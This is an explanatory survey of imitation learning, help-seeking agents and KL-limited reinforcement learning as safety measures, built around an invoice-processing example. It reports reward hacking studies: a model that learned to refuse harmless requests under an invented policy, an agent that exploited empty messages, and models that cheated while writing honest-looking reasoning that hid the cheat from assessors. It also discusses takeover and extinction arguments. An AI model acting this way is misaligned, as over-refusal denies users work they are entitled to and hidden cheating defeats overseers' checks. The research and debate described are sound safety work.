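| Probability of a bad event, if the demonstrator's is one in a billion | No limit below 1 | 1 |

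The unlikeliness theorem constrains the imitator only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−6×10¹⁹). A cruder argument gives a better limit. Since θ is at most 1, no action is more than twice as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator at any step, so the whole event is at most 2^32,768 times as likely. That limit becomes useful when the demonstrator's probability is below about 10⁻⁹⁸⁶⁴. Both thresholds are far too small for an office to measure. The KL limit would drop below its largest possible value only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The one strong guarantee at this scale is that the true policy stays plausible, which fails with a probability of at most about five in a billion.

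The proofs therefore establish that an imitator with only one run can converge to its demonstrator, and that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely. In the experiment, the imitator converged after a few hundred questions, but the conditions were favorable. The candidate policies included the true one by design. The experiment also did not test compounding error, because requests arrived at random whatever the imitator recommended, and a poor recommendation could not lead to stranger requests later. No client was lost in the 20 runs, but even for this simulated agency, that result is consistent at 95 percent confidence with a chance of loss as high as 14 percent per run.

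### How rarely a safe agent can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask for help from a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. They prove that, in the worst case, if the share of steps at which the agent asks goes to zero as the task gets longer, the probability that it causes a catastrophe approaches 1.

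The proof uses a task in which situations are points on a line divided into many short sections. Each section has its own safe action, and the agent can't learn about one section from an answer about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It never gets an answer for at least 9,000 sections and can only guess in those, so it acts wrongly at about 450,000 steps. In this task, a wrong action causes a catastrophe only about once in 40,000 times, because neighboring sections must fit together smoothly. But over 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

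The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn and if similar situations call for similar actions. The algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper follows a standard learning method in familiar situations. It asks when no past situation in which the mentor took the proposed action is close enough to the present one. Over T steps, both the number of questions and the shortfall in total reward grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of steps at which the agent asks is then:

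| Dimensions (n) | Share over a million steps | Share over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Plaut and colleagues call these rates "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The rates assume that the agent learns only from its questions, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded demonstrations could improve them substantially. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. A payment to a new account number that differs from the old one by one digit may look nearly identical on the screen but call for a completely different response.

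### Stopping when the environment has changed

An agent may have to work in an environment that differs from the one in the recordings. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) assumes that a developer has complete recordings of a demonstrator in a training environment, but only the sequence of situations, without the actions, from the same demonstrator's work in a test environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers went, but not how they turned the wheel. Similarly, an office that changes its accounting software might have recordings of every keystroke a clerk made in the old program, but only screen captures from the new one.

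Their agent consists of a policy and a rule for stopping partway through a run. Goel and colleagues require the agent to meet two conditions for a small tolerance ε:

- *Completeness*: in the training environment, the agent stops early in at most a fraction ε of runs.
- *Soundness*: in the test environment, the agent's expected cost before it stops is at most ε higher than the demonstrator's cost under the same stopping rule.

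An agent that always stops at once is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be dangerous.

The SeqRejectron algorithm first finds all the candidate policies that agree with every labeled recording. If the demonstrator is predictable, the demonstrator's policy is one of them. The algorithm then picks one candidate to act and several others as *validators*. The agent stops as soon as any validator would take a different action from the acting candidate.

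The hard part is choosing validators that disagree early enough without knowing which candidate is the true policy. If K validators and one extra policy are drawn at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the extra policy has at most a 1 in K + 1 chance of being the first to disagree with the acting policy. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to turn this into a way of drawing validators that works whichever candidate is the true policy. With 20 validators, late stops can be limited to about 5 percent of the test recordings, on average over the draw, however long the runs are. The full algorithm draws several such sets so that the result holds with high probability.

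Completeness and soundness still require many recordings. Suppose ln|Π| is 100, where |Π| is the number of candidates, and the developer wants 95 percent confidence. Guaranteeing that the agent stops in at most 5 percent of training runs then requires about 1.1 million labeled recordings. With an equal number of unlabeled recordings as well, the agent's extra cost in the test environment is guaranteed to be at most about 18 percent of the maximum cost of a run. If the environment doesn't change, about 17,000 recordings would limit a plain clone's extra cost to 5 percent of that maximum.

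If the demonstrator varies, a single disagreement means little, so the agent adds up the squared Hellinger distances between its policy and each validator's, and stops when a total passes a threshold. To halve the limits on both stopping and extra cost, the developer needs about four times as many labeled recordings for a predictable demonstrator and about 32 times as many for one who varies. Goel and colleagues prove that for a demonstrator who varies, the number of recordings must in general grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, or eightfold each time the limits (ε) are halved.

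The researchers tested a simplified version on a simulated moon lander, using 30 labeled recordings of windless landings and 30 unlabeled recordings of landings in wind. The program chose three validators by a shortcut that the proofs do not cover. Over 20 trials with a suitable threshold, the agent almost never handed over control in calm conditions and reliably did so in wind. As the researchers raised the threshold, the agent handed over control less often and its performance fell toward that of an ordinary clone.

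The guarantee covers only changes the developer already knows about, because the validators depend on recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment. It does not protect against a new type of invoice that nobody has recorded the clerk handling. It also does not generally limit how often the agent stops in the new environment, so an agent that stopped on every invoice in the new software could still pass.

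### When every candidate is wrong

Cohen and colleagues' imitator and SeqRejectron both detect unfamiliar situations by disagreement among candidate policies, so if all the candidates agree on the wrong action, the agent carries on. Suppose an email asks the office to change a supplier's bank details. The clerk would phone the supplier to check, but the agent sees only the screen, and none of its candidates includes a phone call. Every candidate might update the record and pay the new account, and the agent would have no reason to ask for help. More data can make this worse for Cohen and colleagues' imitator. If one wrong candidate fits the clerk's recorded choices better than the others, it may eventually hold so much weight that it is the only plausible one left, and θ, the probability of asking for help, is then exactly zero.

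In theory, the imitator could start with every computer program that represents a policy and give shorter programs more weight. This would cover any clerk whose behavior some program can reproduce from what the agent sees, but it would make s enormous. If the true policy were a program of only 1,000 bits, its starting weight w would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Since α has to be smaller than w, s would exceed 10¹²⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing s by letting the demonstrator do all the work at first, which can quickly raise the true policy's weight if the other candidates behave differently.

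They leave open what happens when no candidate is exactly right, though they think a close approximation would probably be enough if it also makes bad events unlikely. Goel and colleagues prove a result for this case when the demonstrator is predictable. If the best candidate departs from the demonstrator in a fraction Δ of runs, their limits on stopping and extra cost include a term of order √Δ. A best candidate that departs in 1 percent of runs adds roughly 10 percentage points to these limits, before constants, and more recordings do not remove this term.

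### Clerks who are absent or mistaken

An agent that asks for help also needs someone able to answer. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, the demonstrator chooses the action at the same step, and the environment doesn't change in the meantime. This is usually realistic for processing invoices but not for driving at highway speed. The pilot who labeled the drone's flights reacted late even while watching constantly. Rare questions may also be harder to answer well. If θ falls as 1/√t, then after a million steps the agent asks about once every thousand steps, and the clerk has to judge a case without having followed the work that led to it.

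An unfamiliar case may be new to the clerk too. In both of Plaut and colleagues' papers, the guarantee is relative to the mentor. If the clerk makes an irreparable mistake once in 100,000 steps on average, the clerk will almost certainly make at least one in a million steps. A promise that the agent will avoid such mistakes nearly as well as the clerk then gives little protection. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a high-stakes use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use.

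### Stopping too late

Goel and colleagues' first definition of soundness ignores everything that happens after the agent stops. This suits a car that can pull over, but not an agent that stops after sending half of a batch of linked payments. They therefore also analyze a version in which the demonstrator takes over and the total cost covers the whole run. A low total cost then means that the agent did not hand over a situation much worse than the one the demonstrator would have reached alone. This guarantee assumes the demonstrator is ready to take over when the agent stops.

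Some failures leave no time for a handover. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight of game-playing agents, separates catastrophes that a person can prevent just before they happen from those that need earlier action. In its version of the video game Pong, the catastrophe is moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. An overseer can always move it up at the last moment, which takes no skill at the game. Similarly, in the accounts office, the clerk can still cancel a payment that is waiting for release. If the bank sends payments immediately, the agent has to ask before it enters the account number.

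## What if the agent is trained for reward but kept close to a human-like policy?

An invoice agent built on a current language model would be trained only partly by imitation. Developers first train the model to predict human text and copy examples of good answers, which is behavior cloning. They then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn a higher score from a reward function. The score may come from a second model that judges answers, or from a check such as whether a program passes its tests. It never exactly matches what the developer wants, so training can find *reward hacks*, which score well while doing the job badly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model on another model's scores. It learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise its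 own refusal. A language model judge rated it better than Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90 percent of the time.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* ρ, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, in which β sets the price of distance:

maximize E[reward] − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

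If ρ closely copies the clerk, it seems the agent would do better than the clerk without doing anything the clerk would never do.

### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Suppose that training keeps the total divergence over a run, KL(π ‖ ρ), at or below a budget B. Take any event that has probability p under the reference and x under the agent. Sorting all runs into those with the event and those without it cannot increase the divergence, so

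x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ B

The table gives the largest x that satisfies this. KL divergence is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Total KL budget | Event with p = 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nat | 2.7% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nat | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

An agent whose actions decide whether the event happens can reach these values by making every run that contains the event more likely by the same factor. With a budget of 1 nat, a payment to the wrong account that the human-like policy makes in one run in a million can therefore happen in 9.5 percent of runs. Divergence adds up over steps, so an agent that averages 0.001 nat per step uses up that budget in 1,000 steps. Keeping the payment below 1 percent of runs would require a budget of about 0.08 nat for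 the 1,000-step run, or 0.00008 nat per step.

KL(π ‖ ρ) is infinite if the agent π ever does something the reference ρ never does, so any finite budget rules out such behavior. Behavior cloning instead minimizes the divergence from demonstrator to learner, which can be finite even if the learner does things the demonstrator never does.

A penalty is also weaker than a budget, because the agent can move further from the reference policy whenever the extra reward outweighs the penalty. For a single answer, the policy that maximizes the objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, an answer can become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. This factor can grow without limit if rewards are unbounded.

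### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*, ranks the reference's possible plans by score. It keeps the best plans that together make up a fraction q of the reference's probability, then picks one at random in proportion to its probability under the reference.

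With q = 1 the agent is a pure imitator, and as q approaches zero it picks the best-scoring plan the reference could produce. In between, each plan is at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. The expected value of any nonnegative cost is therefore at most 1/q times its value under the reference, even if nobody thought to measure that cost.

With q = 0.01, a payment to the wrong account that the reference policy makes once in a million runs would happen at most once in 10,000 runs. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln(100), or 4.6 nats, and another agent with the same divergence could make that payment in 38 percent of runs. The quantilizer limits how much more likely each plan can become, whereas a KL budget limits only the average logarithm of that increase.

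The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each action separately, because the factors multiply to as much as (1/q)^T over T steps. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, that is about a million. Suppose the clerk chooses between two equally common options at each of the 20 steps, so each possible sequence of choices has a probability of about one in a million. If the options in one harmful sequence always score higher than their alternatives, the agent follows that sequence every time. Quantilizing whole runs avoids this, but the agent would then have to predict suppliers' replies before it starts.

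*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely to be safe. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that limits of this kind restrict the agent's planning in every task, and concludes that they are unlikely to add enough safety to justify the restriction.

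Developers use a closely related method, *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates from the reference policy and takes the one with the highest score. No candidate becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because N draws can raise its chance of appearing by at most a factor of N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on robots, larger values of N increasingly favored candidates whose scores were too optimistic. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. With N = 75, spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised that share by 8 to 9 percentage points.

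### Close to the imitation, far from the person

All of these limits compare the agent with ρ, which is only an imitation of people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping both the agent and the people close to ρ does not limit the agent's divergence from the people. Suppose the clerk never pays an unknown account, but the imitation does so with probability 0.0005. The clerk's divergence from the imitation is then only 0.0005, and an agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it. The agent's divergence from the clerk is infinite, because the agent sometimes makes a payment that the clerk never would.

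Their main theorem concerns new situations. It assumes an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could be producing the clerk's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the office receives its first invoice in Swiss francs. Every program that fits the recordings has a twin that behaves identically until that invoice and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The recordings don't distinguish the twin from the original, because the two programs have made the same predictions so far.

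Let Δ be the number of extra bits needed to write the twin, which must describe the triggering event, the reward function and a search for high-reward actions. Each twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original, so the twins together hold at least that share of the imitator's belief. Once the event has happened, an agent that pursues reward is never more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to produce any sequence of actions. Its divergence from the imitator for the rest of the run is therefore at most Δ ln 2. If Δ is 100 bits, the limit is 69 nats, however long the run continues. Over a million steps, that averages 0.00007 nats per step.

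The agent can also save its budget for departing from the human-like policy by imitating until a suitable event occurs. More recordings help very little, because there is always a simple event that has yet to happen for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Total variation distance is a worse basis for a limit, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the clerk. An agent allowed to shift one percentage point of probability will move all of it to the runs with the highest reward, including runs the clerk would never produce. The linear bound on events still means that a bad event becomes at most Tε more likely, but its implications change. An imitator's mistakes may fall anywhere, while an agent trained for reward can concentrate the whole increase on one event.

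Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an openly available model trained to predict text, played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy that the agent was supposed to stay close to. A fixed penalty for diverging from it either stopped the agent from learning or became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy. The team therefore built a network whose total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

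The agent learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. The agent used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral also predicted more empty messages, so continuing used almost none of the budget. When the conversation was twice as long but the budget was unchanged, the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the agent's in 85 percent of comparisons at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20.

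These budgets were generous. By the event calculation, even if the reference were a perfect copy of a human teacher, 10 nats would let an agent always do something the teacher does only once in 20,000 times. Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers go silent less often than that, so the agent must be further from people than from Mixtral. Their estimate is plausible, but they did not measure it.

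The theorem's assumptions are also far from ordinary training. No computer can run the idealized imitator. The theorem proves that a low-divergence, high-reward policy exists, but not that training would find it. The result is a safety concern only if getting near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the agent could take control of how people reward it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a language model gives simple behaviors enough probability for reinforcement learning to exploit them.

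### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, the help-seeking imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible candidate policy. If the clerk's true policy is among the candidates, the agent diverges from this reference at least as much as it diverges from the clerk, so a limit on its divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the clerk.

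When the candidates disagree, even an agent that copies the clerk perfectly uses up some of its allowed divergence from this reference. The three candidates described earlier contact the supplier about a slightly wrong total 5, 10 and 15 percent of the time. If the clerk's true rate is 10 percent, the perfect copy uses 0.12 nat on each such decision and almost a full nat over eight. The agent avoids this if it asks the clerk whenever the help-seeking imitator would. Cohen and colleagues have not tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large model. They also expect it to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

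Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to several finished models, some of which may be unsafe. Their algorithm repeats these steps up to R times:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Find the probability that every model gives to that answer.
3. Average the s lowest of these probabilities and divide by the average of all k. Accept the answer with the resulting probability.

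If no answer passes, the algorithm abstains. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. With five models, s = 3 and R = 10, if three models each give a harmful answer one time in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other two do.

The models must overlap, meaning they give similar probabilities to the same answers. Their overlap is the average of the s lowest probabilities for each answer, added up over all answers. The algorithm abstains about once in 1,000 times if the overlap is 0.5, and 90 percent of the time if it is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so the limit in the example grows to 1 percent over 1,000 prompts.

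### Limiting the situations as well as the actions

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find a form of compounding error in agents that stay close to their reference policy at every step. One agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a reward that puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patients' health. It learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Each dose looks nearly normal, but over time the patients' glucose levels go far outside the healthy range.

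They propose limiting how far the agent's mix of situations and actions can move from the reference's, as measured by the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². This is the ratio of how often a situation-action pair occurs under the agent to how often it occurs under the reference, averaged over the agent's behavior, minus 1. Raising a situation's share from one in a million to 1 percent adds 0.08 nat to the KL divergence but about 100 to χ².

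The theorem assumes that the reward correlates with what the developer really wants, with correlation r, in the situations the reference reaches. Measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

If r is 0.8 and the measured gain is 0.5, the agent is guaranteed to improve on the reference as long as χ² is below about 0.69. The developer can estimate the measured gain and χ², but r depends on the true reward, which nobody can measure directly.

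Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in simulations. In the traffic task, the reward was average speed, and without a limit the automated cars blocked on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
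| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both limits prevented the worst reward hacking, but for insulin only the χ² limit improved on the reference. These results use the best strength for each limit, which a developer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess. The agent's mix of situations is also hard to measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it. Limits on actions and on situations are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ once an agent takes many steps, as the invoice agent does.

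### Rewards with extreme errors

Even when the KL divergence is small, a high reward may not reflect true usefulness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that are the sum of true usefulness and an error. It proves that if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference, with no gain in usefulness.

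The construction makes a few extreme rewards slightly less rare. Suppose the reference earns more than t with probability 1/t², and the agent raises this to 10/t. For any large t, this adds at least about 10 to the average reward, because 10/t × t = 10. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.01 nat at t = 10,000 and only 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. In the second case, the agent behaves like the reference in all but one run in 100,000, so it is no more useful. The KL budget still limits how often anything unusual happens, but the average reward no longer shows whether training improved the agent.

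If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, a weak enough KL penalty leads to very useful policies. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in two reward models for chatbots. They also searched for word sequences with very high rewards, and using the best one in 1 percent of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the reward by only 0.03. But they doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. An accounts office could avoid the problem by giving its agent one point per correctly filed invoice. If it rewarded the agent in proportion to money saved, one very large disputed bill could outweigh a year of ordinary work.

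### Penalties in recent training

Some developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, leaves it out because such models are expected to move far from where they started. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the reference model would not fit in memory alongside the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. This allows training to continue but removes any limit on total drift. If each stage allowed 1 nat of KL divergence, the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to 9.5 percent after the first stage and 68 percent after the second.

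Recent tests give little reason to rely on the penalty where it is still used. Liu and colleagues trained a model on scores from a judge that did not reason before scoring, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge's evaluation showed much the same reward hacking at every weight. The researchers did not test a fixed budget, which could be much stricter.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute in which models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat on their tasks, but their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve them. Without the penalty, the models wrote about the cheating openly and showed more misaligned behavior in other tests. One possible reason is that the penalty covers every word, and most of the words are reasoning, so a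 model can stay close to the reference by writing ordinary-looking reasoning and deviating only in the few words that carry out the cheat. Neither measuring the distance per word nor reading the reasoning would then reveal the cheating to an assessor.

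## Would an agent that closely followed humans be acceptable?

Suppose the office had an agent that followed its clerk very closely. The bounds would then guarantee that the agent does about as well as the clerk. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the clerk does the job and whether the agent will work under the same conditions.

### What no person has ever done

The most ambitious claim for imitation is that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, which Cohen and Hutter argue in a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept its extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell apart from a person. Since training pushes an imitator to behave just like people,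 Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts this outcome needs a very careful argument for it. They spend most of the paper rebutting six such arguments, the majority of which depend on some part of the imitator acquiring its own goals.

The conclusion covers only extinction, not fraud, accidents or anything else an office might worry about. It also excludes agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term, which Cohen and Hutter consider a real danger. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing heavy burdens on imitators. In their paper on agents trained for reward, Cohen and colleagues describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents kept close to a purely predictive model. The argument could cover that predictive model, but not the agent built from it.

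Cohen and Hutter also assume that an advanced imitator will imitate people well, without saying how well or for how long. Under the theorems, if people never cause some event, the probability that the imitator causes it is at most the squared Hellinger distance between their runs and the imitator's. In the earlier example with 10,000 recordings, log-loss training limits the squared distance to 0.02, so the event could happen in up to 2 percent of runs. Guaranteeing a limit of one in a million would take 200 million recordings, each as long as the imitator's own run, which could last for years.

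That limit is very pessimistic because it covers the case where every departure from human behavior is a catastrophe. Most departures would be slips, and taking control of humanity would require a long series of unusual actions that all serve one goal. An imitator that makes random errors is very unlikely to produce such a series. The argument is therefore plausible, but it depends on the errors being random, and following humans closely does not guarantee that.

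Its first premise is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity. History is therefore little evidence of what a person, or a faithful copy of one, would do with that ability. A copy with only human abilities would face the same obstacles, but then people would be safe because the copy was weak. The second premise is stronger, because few people, however powerful, would want everyone dead, including their own families. That makes extinction unlikely but does not rule out tyranny.

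### When an exact copy is impossible

Copying a person is attractive because the copy "never does anything you wouldn't do", as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. This rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. But Christiano thinks the approach has a serious flaw, because most realistic machines cannot match a person exactly.

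In the essay's example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5 percent of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. The table compares three robots with the person, counting slow and quick successes as different results.

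| Robot | Chance of doing the same as the person | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | KL, robot to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 0.95 | 1.55 | 3.0 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise fails | 0.25% | 0.95 | 1.90 | Infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 1 | 2 | Infinite |

The robot that always fails is at least as close to the person as the other two robots are on every measure. The divergence from person to robot, which training with log loss reduces, is infinite for all three because the person sometimes stacks quickly and the robots never do, so we can't use it to rank them.

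An invoice agent could run into the same problem. Suppose the clerk settles 95 percent of discrepancies by telephone and leaves the rest unsettled at the end of the month, while the agent can only send emails. The agent that most closely matched the clerk would leave every discrepancy unsettled. The office wants the agent to settle them by email, which the clerk never does.

The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes recording a household of people as they respond to things on a computer, then training imitators on the recordings. In the comments, its author replies to Christiano that a good imitator will learn every human skill it is able to learn. This answers the worry about imitators with too little data. But the robot is slow because of its body, so more recordings will not make it faster.

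An assessor could instead count slow and quick stacking as the same result, and the second robot would then match the person perfectly. But someone would have to decide which differences matter, and the guarantee would no longer cover the others. If speed does not count, for example, a robot that takes an hour also passes. Christiano's fallback is to train the robot to maximize a score, such as a person's rating of how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior. This reintroduces a reward function and the possibility of reward hacking.

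Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, accepts that an exact imitation of a person would be as safe as that person. But in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. In his example, it would be harder to build a program whose moves no scholar could tell from those of the Go master Shusaku than to build one that could beat Shusaku.

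Yudkowsky argues that an inexact copy's safety depends on the kind of error it makes. A copy that was just like a trustworthy person but slightly less intelligent would keep most of that person's safety, while a copy that people merely could not tell from a human would offer no protection against harms that people cannot detect. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube as requested but also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. In reply, Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would avoid this problem but does not think it is achievable. An assessor cannot tell the two kinds of copy apart by their error rates. An agent that departs from the clerk in 1 percent of runs might be slightly careless in those runs, or it might be doing something that nobody in the office would notice.

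### People under unusual power or pressure

Even an exact copy of the clerk's policy can do worse than the clerk if it works under different conditions. Suppose the clerk skips the check on a supplier's bank details for 20 percent of invoices when more than 50 are waiting, and otherwise always does it. The queue is that long on two working days out of 20, so the clerk skips about 2 percent of checks. An agent that handles invoices for the whole company always has more than 50 waiting, and skips 20 percent. It does what the clerk would do in every situation, so an assessor would measure a per-step error of zero. The bounds do not cover this case because they assume that the agent and the clerk face the same task.

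Gaining power is a more serious change of conditions. In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, shminux argues that people are reasonably benign when they have little power over others and often stop being so when they gain it. Recordings of harmless people would not show this change. shminux expects that imitators given far more computing power would become a clique hostile to real humans.

In a separate comment exchange about whether a safe imitation must model human values accurately, the post's author argues that complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error for an imitator of people, and that smaller errors would not end the world. The author adds that operators would control what the imitators see and could reward them for cooperating. The argument about errors does not address shminux's objection, which applies to accurate copies too. The argument about operators does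 more to address it, but makes safety depend partly on the operators keeping control, as it does with human employees.

Another commenter notes that a human imitation would have to plan in situations no person has faced. It could copy itself, think faster when given more computing power, and might never get a hug. No amount of recording would cover these situations, and asking the clerk would not settle them either, since the clerk has never been copied.

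### Many copies of one clerk

*Just Imitate Humans?* lists the number of copies and their speed as reasons for optimism, but both also multiply mistakes. A clerk who handles 2,500 invoices a year and pays the wrong account once in 10,000 invoices makes that mistake about once every four years, and few employers would object. Copies of the clerk that handle a million invoices a day with the same error rate would pay the wrong account about 100 times a day. A standard that allowed an error rate one percentage point above the clerk's would permit up to 10,000 more wrong payments a day.

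A human workforce as good as this clerk would make just as many mistakes over a million invoices, so the number of mistakes alone is not an argument against the copies. But unlike people, the copies all make the same mistakes. Suppose a forged letter would fool one clerk in 100, and a criminal sends it to 1,000 offices. With a different clerk in each office, about ten offices pay. If every office uses a copy of the same randomly chosen clerk, there is a 99 percent chance that none pay and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average loss is the same, but the criminal can keep trying new letters on one copy until a letter works, then send that letter to the rest.

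Offices also rely on differences between people when they have one person enter a payment and another approve it. If each independently misses one wrong account in 10,000, both miss one in 100 million. Two copies of the same clerk may overlook the same accounts, in which case the second check adds almost nothing. No measure of closeness to a single clerk would show this, because the failure arises when one copy checks another's work.

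Copying has advantages too. An office would notice 100 wrong payments a day much sooner than one every four years, and a developer could fix the fault in every copy at once. This helps with mistakes that someone detects and can reverse. If a mistake is rare and cannot be undone, the office would have to limit how often it happens in total, which means requiring a much lower error rate from the copies than from the clerk.

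### Abilities that people lack

A standard that required agents to match humans closely would also rule out improvements on human behavior. A car that copied human drivers perfectly would meet that standard better than Waymo's driverless cars, but it would have about 20 times as many serious crashes as Waymo reports for them.

The difficulty of imitating people may also put careful developers at a disadvantage. Wei Dai, another commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, argues that an imitator has to reproduce people in full detail, including habitual errors that have nothing to do with the job. A system trained for reward needs to model people only as closely as its task requires, so it could become capable, and dangerous, sooner. The post's author replies that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually face. For an invoice agent, that is a much smaller task than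 modeling a whole person.

To raise the ceiling, Christiano suggests in *Against mimicry* that the AI imitate a person who has help from another AI. Developers could repeat this, using each imitator as the assistant in the next round, but imitation errors could then compound. Suppose each new imitator departs from its demonstrator in 1 percent of runs, and each demonstrator consults the current assistant ten times per run. The first imitator copies a person working alone. The second may depart from what a person with a perfect assistant would do in up to 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 percent of runs. For the third, the limit is 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 percent, which rules nothing out. The real figure would be lower if the people noticed some of their assistants' mistakes.

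Yudkowsky has a different objection, which applies even if every copy is perfect. If each person in a large organization works for one day and passes messages to others, and nobody understands the whole project, the organization could do something that all of them would have refused to do alone. Even if they are all honest and kind, they can judge only what they understand. Christiano replies that harmful behavior comes from specific pressures within a system, not simply from combining people. The aim is to combine them without creating those pressures, and Christiano hopes that experiments on simple tasks will show whether this works.

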